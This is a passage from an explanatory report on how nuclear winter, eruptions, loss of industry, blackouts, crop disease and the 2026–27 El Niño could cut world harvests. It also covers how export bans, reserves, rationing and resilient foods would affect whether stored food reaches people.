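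Farmers who save their own seed would face a similar problem. *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*, a 2025 study, combined a crop model with genetic data to estimate how badly each landrace of barley, maize, rice and sorghum would suit the climate after a war. Landraces are traditional varieties that farmers have bred locally over generations. The mismatch was worst where the climate changed most. When tested against trials of maize landraces planted side by side across Mexico, the method detected a signal of the varieties' adaptation to their home climates. A better-suited variety existed for most places, but the best ones often grew far away and across a border. Seed kits would therefore have to contain foreign seed, and a country that waited until the war to get it would need the kind of trade that Xia's team assumed would stop.

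Several other factors would make harvests worse than the two main studies calculate. Xia's crop model does not include killing frosts or pollinators, and it assumes that irrigated fields always have enough water. Some of Jägermeyr and colleagues' models also omit direct frost damage. Neither study reduces the supply of fertiliser, fuel, pesticides or labour. Jehn cited an estimate that losing farm inputs such as fertiliser and pesticides could cut production by up to 70 per cent, partly in addition to the climate losses. This would most affect countries whose industry the bombs had destroyed and those that import their fertiliser.

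The Penn State team also tried to account for the omitted effect of ultraviolet light. Nitrogen oxides from the explosions would add to the ozone loss caused by hot soot, letting through more UV-B, a damaging band of ultraviolet light. The team estimated that this could reduce maize production by a further 7 per cent, with UV-B peaking six to eight years after the war. Mulhollem added this to the 80 per cent to get a worst case of 87 per cent. The sum is probably too high for any single year, since the cold does most of its damage in the first few years, before UV-B peaks. The ultraviolet damage would mainly slow the recovery. Jehn noted that it seems to matter only in the most severe wars.

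Some omissions could make the estimates too high. Soot scatters sunlight as well as blocking it, and plants use scattered light more efficiently than direct sun, so the loss from dimming may be somewhat smaller than modeled. Jägermeyr and colleagues also expected less ozone near the ground, where it harms crops, and noted that extra ultraviolet light can make some plants more resistant to pests. They could not quantify any of these effects. Farmers would also respond to rising prices by planting fallow land and tending their crops more carefully, which neither study includes.

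The National Academies committee found major gaps in research on how sudden cooling affects yields, livestock and fisheries, and warned against simply reversing the results of gradual-warming studies. It also recommended comparing models, but their makers tested all of them on crops grown in something close to today's light, and comparison would not fix that shared weakness. In February 2026, Jehn wrote that researchers at Penn State and ALLFED were still running trials of crops in chambers that imitate the light of a nuclear winter. He wanted small field trials to follow.

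## Other events that could cut harvests worldwide

Researchers have done far more crop modelling for nuclear winter than for any other cause of a worldwide harvest failure. The other causes range from rare volcanic eruptions to droughts that hit several regions at once, and in some of them, reaching stored food would be a bigger problem than the lost crops.

### Volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts

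A large eruption cools the climate mainly through sulphur. Sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere turns into sulphate, a haze of tiny droplets that spreads around the world and reflects sunlight into space. Sulphate absorbs much less sunlight than soot, so it does not heat the surrounding air and rise with it. Most of it sinks out of the stratosphere within a few years.

The best-documented case is Mount Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, which erupted on 10 April 1815. According to *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification*, the eruption put about 60 Tg of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the surface for several years. North-eastern North America and central and western Europe cooled most, while Southeast Asia lost much of its summer rain. By one estimate, up to 105,000 people died worldwide.

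The food crisis came in 1816, a year after Tambora erupted, when summer harvests failed. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of the economics of rare disasters, describes crop failures on several continents and higher food prices, followed by hunger and epidemics in Europe, the United States and China. Political turmoil in Europe just after the Napoleonic Wars made the crisis worse, so it is hard to say how much of the suffering the eruption caused. To address this, *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* records crop failures and price rises separately from reports of hunger, begging and famine. It also notes outbreaks of typhus without assuming that hunger caused them.

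*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* gives a cooling of 1.9°C (±0.2°C) for the world's land in 1816, and *Healthcare Settings and Infection Prevention*, a medical history of the typhus epidemic that struck Tuscany in 1817, gives 0.4 to 0.7°C for the whole planet. Land covers about 29 per cent of the Earth, so 1.9°C of cooling on land alone would lower the global average by about 0.55°C. The two figures agree if the oceans cooled by less than about 0.2°C.

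The nuclear winter simulations give a rough estimate of how much Tambora's eruption would reduce harvests today. In Jägermeyr and colleagues' simulation, 5 Tg of soot cooled the world by 1.8°C and cut staple crop production by 10.8 per cent. If losses are proportional to cooling, a global cooling of 0.4 to 0.7°C would cut production by 2 to 4 per cent. In Xia's simulation of the same war, cropland cooled by up to 1.5°C and crop calories fell by 7 per cent, so a cooling of 1.9°C on land would cut calories by about 9 per cent. The range of 2 to 9 per cent is crude, because sulphate and soot change rainfall and light in different ways and Tambora's cooling was very uneven.

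If such a loss lasted three years, it would add up to between three weeks' and three months' worth of food. The world's reserves could cover that, even at their yearly low, and the eruption would leave them intact except near the volcano. If exporters kept selling, today's world could also handle the same loss more easily than people did in 1816, when there were no railways to bring grain from regions with better harvests.

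Eruptions of Tambora's size or larger happen once or twice in a thousand years. The next one could cool the surface more than Tambora did, even with the same amount of sulphur. *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification* compares simulations of the 1815 Tambora eruption with simulations of a similar eruption in a warmer future climate. As the ocean warms, its surface layer mixes less with the water below, so a thinner layer takes up the cooling and its temperature falls further.

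Much larger eruptions, sometimes called super-eruptions, are harder to assess. The cooling grows more slowly than the amount of sulphur released, because droplets in a dense cloud collide and merge, and bigger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall out sooner. Nobody has measured how far this would limit the cooling from an eruption many times the size of Tambora, so the harvest loss could be several times Tambora's or not much greater.

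An asteroid or comet impact could darken the sky with rock dust, sulphur and soot from the fires it started. Dust falls out faster than soot, so an impact that lit few fires would probably cause one or two poor harvests, while one that burned forests over whole continents would resemble a severe nuclear winter. García Martínez and colleagues count only an exceptionally large object as a possible cause of a sunlight-reduction scenario. As with a volcanic eruption, food stored far from the site would survive, along with the ports and railways needed to move it.

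### How electricity and industry could fail

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) discusses four events that could shut down power grids, and most industry with them, over much of the world.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere harms nobody directly, but its gamma rays set off an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics almost instantly. A single explosion could affect the whole of the contiguous United States. A solar storm can do similar harm to power grids. The sun throws out a cloud of charged particles that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and this can permanently damage large transformers. Manufacturers build many of these transformers to order and need 12 to 24 months to deliver one, even when the power supply is working. The damage from either event would probably be regional unless several warheads exploded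 or the storm was extremely strong.

The other two causes are a coordinated cyberattack on many countries' grids or industries, and a pandemic so deadly that people stay away from work and maintenance stops. Cyberattacks so far have been limited, and the pandemic would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19. García Martínez and colleagues add that rapid progress in artificial intelligence could raise the risk of both through large-scale cybercrime and new biological weapons.

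### Harvests without factory inputs

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what the loss of industry would do to maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories in human diets. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across and compared yields with four inputs: nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They also took account of temperature, moisture and soil. Their model has the form

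$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected yield in a cell, each $x$ is an input or a feature of the land, and each $\beta$ measures its effect. They fitted it to 80 per cent of the cells and tested it on the rest. They then lowered the inputs to what farmers would have after the disaster and calculated the new yields.

In the first year, farmers still have some supplies. The world's above-ground diesel stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Tractors can therefore keep running if governments reserve three-quarters of the diesel for farming, although trucks, trains and emergency generators would also need it. Unused nitrogen fertiliser from the previous year amounts to about 12 per cent of normal use, and the researchers assume that pesticide stocks are similarly small.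 Electric and diesel irrigation pumps stop immediately. Irrigated land is only a fifth of cropland but grows 40 per cent of the world's food.

From the second year, fuel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone. People have slaughtered most livestock and kept one draft animal for every 5 hectares. Each animal's manure supplies about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, or 8 kg per hectare, compared with the roughly 75 kg of manufactured nitrogen that farmers apply to the average hectare of cropland today.

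| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

García Martínez and colleagues took their figures from this study, but the 37 per cent they give as the wheat loss without any inputs is the first-year figure. Soybeans do well at first because they fix nitrogen from the air, but they depend heavily on machinery. Most of the rice loss occurs in the first year.

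The regions that supply the world's export markets suffer most. Yields in North America and Oceania fall by about 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent in the second, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 per cent. Africa's average loss is about 26 per cent and changes little between the two years, because many farmers there already use few inputs. Africa would still be in serious trouble, since its harvests are already small and it has only about four months of food in store.

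The method compares fields that get plenty of fertiliser and machinery today with fields that get little, and assumes that the first kind would come to resemble the second. But farmers who already work without tractors have suitable seed, trained animals and the necessary skills, all of which a farmer in Iowa who loses diesel would lack. Most maize farmers buy hybrid seed every year from specialised companies, and seed saved from hybrids yields less. Moersdorf and colleagues had no worldwide data on seed or skills and think that most of the factors they left out would make the losses larger. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a fall of 60 per cent.

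Other problems with the model are harder to assess. It overestimates yields where they are already low, which probably makes its estimates of African losses too low. It also implies that rice would yield over 10 per cent more without pesticides, most likely because the maps of pesticide use and rice harvests do not match well. Because it multiplies the effects of the inputs, it may exaggerate the loss when several disappear together. For example, a field short of water gains little from fertiliser, so it also loses little when the fertiliser runs out.

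If all crops fared like these four, the world would grow a little over half of its present crop calories from the second year on, about the share that people eat directly today. With complete feed diversion, people could eat as many crop calories as they do now, but much less meat and milk. If animals and biofuel plants kept their usual share, a six-month store would run out about five months into the second year.

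Moersdorf and colleagues suggest using the first year, before the larger losses begin, to build wagons and hand tools, set up communications that work without the grid, and teach farmers to control pests and keep the soil fertile by rotating crops. Engineers would use the same year to repair the grid. If they restored power and fertiliser production before the next planting season, they would prevent the larger losses.

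### Food in a long blackout

In a blackout, cities may run short of food long before the harvest fails. The pumps that fuel trucks, refrigerated warehouses and mills all need electricity, and shops and their suppliers need the internet to place orders and take payment.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a system-dynamics model of these links, which follows stocks and flows over time and lets each part affect the others. The model covers the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. The researchers checked it against the 2019 Venezuelan blackouts and then simulated two disasters in the United States.

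In one scenario, a cyberattack badly damages the US power grid, and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. Americans eat substantially less, but the country could probably still give everyone enough calories if it shared food fairly. In another, an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion disables the grid over most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could cause a famine.

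Richards estimated that food stores in the United States would last 21 to almost 70 months, assuming that roads and power stations kept working. Without that assumption, Blouin and colleagues found that people could starve within a year of the pulse, while much of the grain would presumably still be in rural silos. The number of months in store is therefore a poor guide to how long people would eat if infrastructure failed.

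The evidence is better for short blackouts than for long ones. The worst Venezuelan outage lasted about a week, and the model extrapolates from that to a year. During a long outage, people might adapt in ways the model leaves out, such as moving closer to the grain, or order might break down. The simulations also cover a single country, which could receive fuel, transformers and food from the rest of the world, but no such help would be available after a worldwide failure.

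### Bad harvests in several regions and crop disease

Ordinary drought, heat or floods could cause a multiple breadbasket failure if they struck more places at once than usual. Wescombe and colleagues set the threshold for such failures at a 10 per cent loss, which would take 1.2 months of food from stores each year if consumption did not change. Stores could cover one such year and probably two, though a second would leave little in the countries that hold less than two months' grain. García Martínez and colleagues report that climate change is already making such failures more likely.

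Crop diseases usually attack one crop or a group of related ones, so the damage depends on how much of the world's food comes from those crops and how similar their varieties are. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the maize crop in the United States because most American hybrids shared a trait that made them vulnerable to it. The world uses about 830 million tonnes of wheat a year. A disease that destroyed half of the wheat harvest would remove about 14 per cent of the world's cereals, a larger loss than any since 1961.

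A crop disease could last several seasons, until breeders found resistant varieties and companies had multiplied the seed. But farmers could plant other crops in the meantime, which would be much harder under a darkened sky. The disease also wouldn't damage grain in silos or the means to move it. A deliberate attack could spread several diseases at once and so affect more than one crop. Richards lists widespread biological warfare among the possible causes of a worldwide agricultural disaster but thinks none would be likely to end all crop production.

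### The El Niño of 2026–27

El Niño is a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and shifts rainfall around the world, bringing drought to some farming regions and floods to others. It is one of the main ways distant harvests can fail together. The current El Niño is the strongest since modern records began in 1950, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)*. WMO expects it to peak in December or January, with a nearly 100 per cent chance that El Niño conditions will last through March and an 80 per cent chance that they will last through March to May.

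In early October, *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Conditions and Alerts* (2026), from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, gave an 83 per cent chance that El Niño's October to December average would exceed every event since 1950. NOAA added that a stronger El Niño makes the usual effects on weather more likely but does not guarantee them. Xinhua's *Record-breaking El Nino set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) reported that WMO forecasts too little rain in much of Southeast Asia and the Pacific in the coming months, which could put farming there under pressure.

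So far the damage to the world's harvest is modest. On 4 December, FAO forecast cereal production of 3,000 million tonnes in 2026, 1.7 per cent less than in 2025. It expects the world to use 2,974 million tonnes in 2026/27, so this harvest would cover a year's use. The fall is about a third the size of the record crop loss of 1988, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The World Bank's *Food prices climb as conflicts and El Niño tighten grain supplies*, published in November, reports USDA forecasts that world wheat and rice production will each fall by 2 per cent and maize by 3 per cent. The World Bank attributes the fall in rice, the first in a decade, to El Niño's effect on Asian harvests. American wheat production is forecast to fall by 23 per cent, to its lowest level since 1970–71, but the loss for the world is small because other countries grow most of the wheat. Attacks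 on Black Sea ports and shipping have also reduced exports and raised prices.

The 2027 harvests will be the larger test. Farmers in the southern hemisphere are planting maize now, and FAO expects South Africa to plant about 10 per cent less because of weather risk and input costs. Prospects in Argentina are good, and demand for feed and ethanol is encouraging farmers in Brazil to plant. Expensive fertiliser and fuel are also discouraging wheat planting in several large producing countries. The world therefore faces bad weather and costly inputs at the same time, both in a mild form.

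Grain stocks are intact but somewhat lower. The World Bank expects maize stocks to fall to 21.5 per cent of yearly use, the lowest since 2012–13, wheat stocks to 34 per cent and rice stocks to 37.2 per cent. It forecasts that food prices will rise by 10 per cent in 2026 and 7 per cent in 2027. If the conflicts continued and El Niño's effects were stronger than expected, prices in 2027 would be another 12 per cent higher, above their 2022 level. About 779 million people were already severely short of food in 2025, and higher prices would hurt them even though the world has enough grain.

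### The events compared

The losses in the table are falls in crop production, before any animal feed is diverted to people. The figures for a Tambora-sized eruption and for wheat disease come from the rough calculations above.

| Event | Loss of production | Duration | Condition of stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption the size of Tambora | About 2–9% | 2–3 years | Intact |
| Much larger eruption | Very uncertain | Several years | Intact except near the volcano |
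| Large asteroid or comet | Slight to nearly total, depending on size | One year to many | Intact except near the impact |
| Nuclear winter | 7–11% with 5 Tg of soot, about 90% with 150 Tg | 7–15 years | Partly destroyed in the countries at war |
| Worldwide loss of electricity and industry | 15–37% in the first year, then 35–48% or more | Until power and industry return | Mostly intact, but hard to move and process |
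| Multiple breadbasket failure | 10% or more | Usually one or two seasons | Intact, though exporters may hold them back |
| Disease that destroys half the world's wheat | About 14% of cereals | Several seasons, until farmers have resistant seed | Intact |
| El Niño of 2026–27 | 1.7% of cereals in 2026, unknown for 2027 | One or two seasons | Intact, with maize stocks at their lowest since 2012–13 |

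## Whether stored food would reach the people who need it

Most of the events described so far would leave the bulk of the world's stored food intact, but people could still starve if it did not reach them. World totals don't show who could get the food. If harvests failed and China kept its large reserves, for example, the rest of the world would run out of wheat and coarse grains within two months at its present rate of use.

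Stored food also doesn't always reach the people who need it within a country. Before people can eat stored wheat, a government has to allow its sale, trains or ships have to carry it, a mill has to grind it, and households have to be able to pay for it.

### Export bans

When grain becomes scarce or expensive, governments of exporting countries come under pressure to keep it at home. The agricultural economics magazine *Choices* listed 15 countries that had restricted food exports as of April 2008. China and India both banned rice exports, although rice was not scarce. *What's Behind the Surge in Global Rice Prices?* reports that the 2007–08 harvest was the largest on record and that world stocks rose, yet the price of American long-grain rice more than doubled within a year, to $950 a ton. *Factors Behind the Rise in Global Rice Prices in 2008* attributes the increase to export restrictions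 and panic buying by large importers, together with a weak dollar and record oil prices.

Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, worked out why such policies defeat themselves. Suppose the harvest falls by a fraction $v$ and nobody draws on stocks. Prices must then rise until people use that much less. If a 1 per cent price rise makes people cut their use by $\varepsilon$ per cent, domestic prices must rise by about $v/\varepsilon$. Governments that ban exports or cut import tariffs let only a fraction $\theta$ of the world price rise reach their own shops, so the world price has to rise by

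$$p = \frac{v}{\varepsilon\,\theta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a 2 per cent harvest loss raises domestic prices by 10 per cent. If every government passes only half of the world price rise on to its consumers, the world price rises by 20 per cent and consumers still pay 10 per cent more. Martin and Anderson compare this to a stadium crowd standing up for a better view, which helps nobody and leaves anyone still seated seeing less.

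Export restrictions and tariff cuts by importers together caused an estimated 45 per cent of the rise in the world rice price in 2006–08 and 30 per cent of the rise in the wheat price. Export bans alone account for less.

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Vietnam suspended new rice export contracts. The price of Thai rice, which a drought was already pushing up, rose by about a quarter between February and April. Vietnam lifted its limits in May, and no panic on the scale of 2008 followed.

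Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set off a wave of food export restrictions. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) found that the number of countries restricting food exports rose from 3 to 16 by early April, and that their measures covered about 17 per cent of the calories traded worldwide. The Grocer's *As food export bans spread like wildfire* gives the 2008 peak as 17.2 per cent. *Food export restrictions have eased as the Russia-Ukraine war continues* (Glauber, Laborde and Mamun, 2023) reports that the number of countries reached 23 in late May before restrictions eased. The World Bank's *How export restrictions are impacting global food prices* estimated that the measures raised the prices of wheat, rice and soybean oil by 9 per cent or more.

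Most food never crosses a border, so restrictions on 17 per cent of trade affect only about 4 per cent of what the world eats. Most of the restricted food stayed in the countries that grew it, where people ate or stored it. The price effects were still large and uneven. Verschuur, Murgatroyd and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the resilience of global grain supplies*, simulated trade bans like those of 2022 and 2023 among 177 countries. India's ban on rice exports lowered prices in India and hurt consumers in sub-Saharan Africa and several parts of Asia. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) likewise reports that, across crops, a production loss in India does the most harm to low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

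IFPRI observed that in past crises, when one country announced export restrictions, others often followed, and importers then rushed to find new suppliers. *International crop trade networks* (2019) found the rice trade especially prone to such cascades.

There is also reason for optimism, because trade mostly rerouted after 2022. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a review, describes how trade quickly rearranged after the loss of direct flows between Russia and the European Union, with longer routes and higher costs. In Verschuur and colleagues' simulations, the bans did less damage worldwide than the rise in fuel and fertiliser prices, partly because importers could buy elsewhere. Buying elsewhere depends on someone having grain to sell, as was the case in 2008, 2020 and 2022.

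### How reserves and trade work together

*Reserves and trade jointly determine exposure to food supply shocks* (Marchand, Carr et al., 2016) models how one country's bad harvest spreads through the cereal trade. Suppose a country that normally grows 100 tonnes and holds 10 in reserve loses a fifth of its harvest. It first uses 5 tonnes of its reserves, since the model lets it draw on only half. It then eats slightly less and passes almost all of the remaining 15-tonne shortfall to its trading partners by exporting less and importing more. Each partner covers its part in the same way. The shortfall spreads until reserves absorb it or it reaches countries that cannot pass it on, where people eat less.

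The researchers simulated a 20 per cent loss in each country in turn, using trade and reserves from around 1996, 2003 and 2009. Although world cereal reserves fell from 26 to 19 per cent of a year's production between 1996 and 2009, the average affected country had to cut its consumption in only 7 of the simulations for 2009, compared with 18 for 1996.

Most of the improvement came from a change in where reserves were held. In 1996 a few countries, such as China, held very large reserves and many had none on record. When the researchers kept the 1996 trade network but gave each country its 2009 ratio of reserves to supply, the figure fell from 18 to 6. They concluded that the distribution of reserves matters more than the total. China now holds about half of the world's wheat and coarse grain reserves, so some of the improvement may since have disappeared.

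The growth of trade made it easier for a country to cover its own bad harvest, but it exposed countries that relied on one supplier. The largest losses countries suffered from failed harvests abroad all began in the United States, and several Central American and Caribbean countries that buy American grain were among the most exposed.

The model has no prices, and only one country's harvest fails at a time. Its exporters also fill their partners' extra orders until the loss overwhelms them, whereas an export ban would stop those shipments. The model therefore describes an ordinary crisis with cooperative exporters, and real exposure would be greater.

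### Trade after a worldwide harvest failure

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) examined crop losses that strike nearly every country at once. They started with 2022 trade in four staple crops and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, without letting countries find new trading partners. They compared the worst year of a nuclear winter with 37 Tg of soot to a worldwide loss of industry after farmers had used up their fuel and fertiliser. The typical country's wheat yields fall by about the same amount in both scenarios.

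| Crop | Imports lost after a loss of industry | Imports lost in a nuclear winter (37 Tg) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% in most countries, 40–60% in some | Up to 100% in the United States, Norway and Mongolia |
| Rice | 20–30% in most countries | 30–50% in most countries |
| Maize | Similar losses worldwide | Most or all in nearly all northern countries |
| Soybeans | 20–40% in most countries | Large losses, except for countries that buy from Brazil |

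Nuclear winter does more damage to trade because the cold is worst at high latitudes, where the United States, Canada and Russia grow much of the grain that other countries buy. Türkiye alone would lose about 8 million tonnes of wheat imports. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left, and if it stopped selling, the wheat trade would effectively end. India would grow the most wheat but eat nearly all of it.

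The rice trade holds up better because India, the largest exporter, stays fairly warm and uses relatively little fertiliser and fuel. But India might still restrict exports, as it did in 2008 and 2023, when its harvests were far better than they would be in a nuclear winter.

The assumption that exports fall in proportion to yields is optimistic. If a country that grows 100 tonnes, eats 70 and exports 30 lost 30 per cent of its harvest, it would export 21 tonnes and keep 49 under this assumption. A government that fed its own people first would keep all 70 and export nothing. Even a 10 per cent loss would cut its exports by a third. Jehn and colleagues expect many governments to ban exports, and describe their results as the minimum change to expect. However, they leave out exporters' grain stocks and the grain exporters could free by feeding less to animals, both of which could help importers.

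Exporters may also have little to lose if trade collapses. Argentina, Russia, the United States and Brazil, all major food exporters, are among the ten countries Richards lists as having the lowest imports relative to the size of their economies, at 15 to 19 per cent. Import share is a crude measure of dependence on trade, because a cheap import such as fertiliser or a machine part can be hard to replace.

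New Zealand would be in a very different position from most importers, because it could feed itself by keeping its food exports, without any reserve. Wilson, Prickett and Boyd (2022), in *Estimating Food Security after Nuclear Winter*, calculated that these exports, mostly dairy produce, contain 8,150 kcal a day per inhabitant, or 3.9 times what the population eats. If a severe nuclear winter cut food production by 61 per cent, the foods now exported would still supply 1.5 times what New Zealanders eat.

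New Zealand's food exports would do little for the rest of the world. They contain enough calories for about 20 million people at 2,100 kcal a day, but in the nuclear winter scenario they would feed fewer than 8 million, and New Zealand itself has about 5 million people. The estimate assumes that farms and dairies keep working, although New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all of its refined fuel. Wilson and colleagues still advise the government to plan how to share food fairly, because they expect world trade to collapse after a nuclear war.

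### From silo to shop

A country can have plenty of grain and still run short in places, as Ukraine did in 2022. Sandeep Jagtap and colleagues, who surveyed experts on Ukraine's food system that year, reported wheat stocks equal to 114 per cent of a year's demand. But Russian attacks made it dangerous to move the grain, and some cattle farmers slaughtered their animals because they could not get feed. Exports by land were slow because Ukraine's railways use a wider track than most of the European Union's, so workers had to reload grain or change the wheels on wagons at the border.

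Ukraine still had a working government, electricity most of the time, and neighbours that sent fuel, money and food. A wider disaster could remove all of these, as in the year-long US blackout that Blouin and colleagues simulated. Such a blackout could cause a famine despite the country's large food stores.

Much of the damage from a nuclear war would be to places where trade is concentrated. Thomson and Ingram, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, expect that transport, shipping, energy and communications hubs in the warring states might be hit several times. They note that at least 70 per cent of world trade takes place within or with the global North. Chan, Dal Prá and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Reconsidered*, argue that even a limited war could hit the ports and narrow passages that shipping depends on, and cut off fuel, fertiliser and medicine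 as well as food.

Chan and colleagues also estimate that expected deaths peak for wars with 250 to 550 detonations. By Xia's figures, the world could still feed everyone after middle-sized wars close to this range if people shared food equally, diverted animal feed to human use and wasted no food at home. Distribution could therefore matter most after these wars.

In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, October 2026), Nick Ritchie of the University of York brings together research on how failures spread between food, water, energy, trade, finance and government. Companies and governments have built these systems for efficiency, with little spare capacity, so he argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could overwhelm governments far from the explosions just when people most needed them. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams,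 2025) makes a similar case about markets, supply chains and digital networks. Failures could plausibly spread this way, but nobody has seen it happen on this scale, and the rerouting of trade after 2022 shows that some systems adapt faster than their critics expect.

### Prices and hoarding

Food that reaches a shop may still be too expensive. FAO found that rice prices inside developing countries typically rose by about 30 per cent between the third quarters of 2007 and 2008, and by up to 90 per cent in some. FAO's *The State of Food Insecurity in the World* (2011) reports that a household spending 35 per cent of its budget on staple foods lost 9 per cent of its real income when those foods became about 26 per cent more expensive.

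A worldwide harvest failure could raise prices far more. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) models the cereal market through several years of poor yields. Prices rose more than tenfold in several scenarios, even after farmers planted more land and traders used their stocks. Even if it spent its whole income on staples, the household in FAO's example could not buy its usual amount once prices passed 2.9 times the old level, and at ten times the old level it could buy 29 per cent of that amount.

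Hinge and colleagues also found that wrong forecasts of the yield loss made the outcome worse. Overly optimistic forecasts did more harm than overly pessimistic ones, presumably because people who expect a quick recovery eat too much of the stored food in the first years.

Hoarding can empty shops even when the supply of food is normal. Shops typically hold a few days' stock. If a fifth of households each buy two extra weeks of food in the same week, sales rise by 40 per cent, which takes almost three extra days' worth of food off the shelves. That food then belongs to people who had the money and storage space to buy early. Anglia Ruskin University's *Experts show how major UK food crisis might occur* reports from a study with 39 experts that sudden shortages and price rises can cause unrest.

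The Bengal famine of 1943 combined most of these problems. Other Indian provinces had stopped rice from leaving, wartime spending had pushed up prices, and traders and better-off households bought rice early. The price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that Bengal had not had an exceptional shortage of food, and that people starved because they could no longer afford it. Other historians think the shortage was larger, but they agree that labourers lost buying power.

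### What makes rationing work

Rationing makes access to food depend less on income. Britain, which imported most of its food before the Second World War, ran one of the most successful schemes. Its food imports roughly halved during the war, yet the average diet stayed close to 3,000 kcal a day and many poor people ate better than before.

British officials began planning for rationing in 1936 and had printed ration books by the outbreak of war. They registered the whole population in September 1939 and began rationing bacon, butter and sugar the following January. Each household registered with particular shops, and the Ministry of Food supplied every shop according to its number of registered customers. Households could therefore count on getting their ration, which took away much of the reason to hoard. Price controls and subsidies kept the ration affordable for the poor.

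The scheme also left bread and potatoes, the main sources of energy, unrationed throughout the war, so a miner and an office worker could have the same rations and both eat enough. To make this possible, millers raised the share of each grain kept in the flour from a little over 70 per cent to 85 per cent, and farmers ploughed up pasture and kept fewer pigs and hens.

Britain could leave bread unrationed during the Second World War because ships kept bringing a reduced but steady supply of food from North America and elsewhere. In a worldwide shortage no such supply would come, and bread would have to be rationed too, as it was in Britain from 1946 to 1948. Officials would then need to set different rations for children, labourers and pregnant women. British rationing lasted 14 years, so a long duration need not make a scheme fail, but people put up with it on a far better diet than a severe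 nuclear winter would allow.

A government would also have to find the food. Britain bought much of its supply at the docks, where a ministry could count it. Where millions of small farmers grow the food, officials have to collect it from them, and farmers have good reason to hide some if they expect a worse year to follow. Taking too much from farmers contributed to China's famine of 1959 to 1961. The government would also have to act quickly. Britain took four months to start rationing, but in Cropper and Harwell's Indian example even a two-week delay did harm.

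India is better prepared to distribute stored food than it was in 1985. Its government now gives about 800 million people 5 kg of grain each a month through about half a million local shops, so it already has the recipient lists, warehouses and transport that a rationing scheme needs. The ration provides about 560 kcal per person a day. To supply 2,100 kcal, the shops would have to hand out almost four times as much grain.

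## Which foods could be produced before stores run out

When a disaster stops most harvests, stored food has to last until people can produce other food. García Martínez and colleagues call the foods that could replace the lost harvests "resilient foods" and set three conditions for them. The food must be able to feed a large share of the world, its production must hold up during the disaster, and that production must increase fast enough to feed people before stores run out.

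The last condition can be put as a sum. Suppose harvests fall short of people's needs by a share $s$, and new foods first appear in month $a$ and grow steadily until they close the gap in month $b$. Stores then have to supply

$$R = s\,\frac{a+b}{2}$$

months of food. If harvests cover 30 per cent of needs and new foods start in month 3 and close the gap by month 24, the stores must hold about 9.5 months of food. That is roughly what the world has in May, by Rivers and colleagues' estimate, if it stops feeding crops to animals at once. If the new foods arrived six months later, the stores would need to hold 13.7 months. A real nuclear winter would allow a little more time than this, because the worst harvests come in the third and fourth years.

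Rivers and colleagues modelled five resilient foods in a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot. The table gives the timing they assumed.

| Food | When work starts | How far it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | After 1 month | 63,000 km² of new farms a month, up to 10% of the calories people eat |
| Sugar from wood | After 2 months | Two-thirds of the world's paper mills switch to sugar |
| Protein from natural gas | After 2 months | Companies build factories until month 33 |
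| Greenhouses | After 2 months | 190 million hectares |
| Cold-tolerant crops in the tropics | Planting after 2 months, harvest after 10 | Wherever crops still grow |

### Cold-tolerant crops in the tropics

With 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, most farmland outside the tropics would freeze. Much of the tropics would stay free of frost in the growing season but would be too cold and dark for rice or maize to grow well. Farmers there could plant potatoes, rapeseed, sugar beet and wheat instead. In Rivers and colleagues' crop model, potatoes and sugar beet gave the most calories per hectare, rapeseed the most fat and wheat the most protein. Their scenario increased potatoes from 1.7 to 14 per cent of the world's food cropland and rapeseed from 2.5 to 7 per cent, and halved the area of maize, rice, soybeans and several other crops.

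These changes raised the harvest in the coldest year from 11 to 17 per cent of normal. To apply the gain to single countries, the researchers used the rule

$$r' = r^{0.8},$$

where $r$ is the share of the normal harvest that survives without the change and $r'$ the share with it. A country with half its harvest left would get 57 per cent, and a country with nothing left would still get nothing. JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues (2025), in *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*, give a figure for the 2025 simulation by Simon Blouin and colleagues: moving crops roughly doubles world food production in the worst years.

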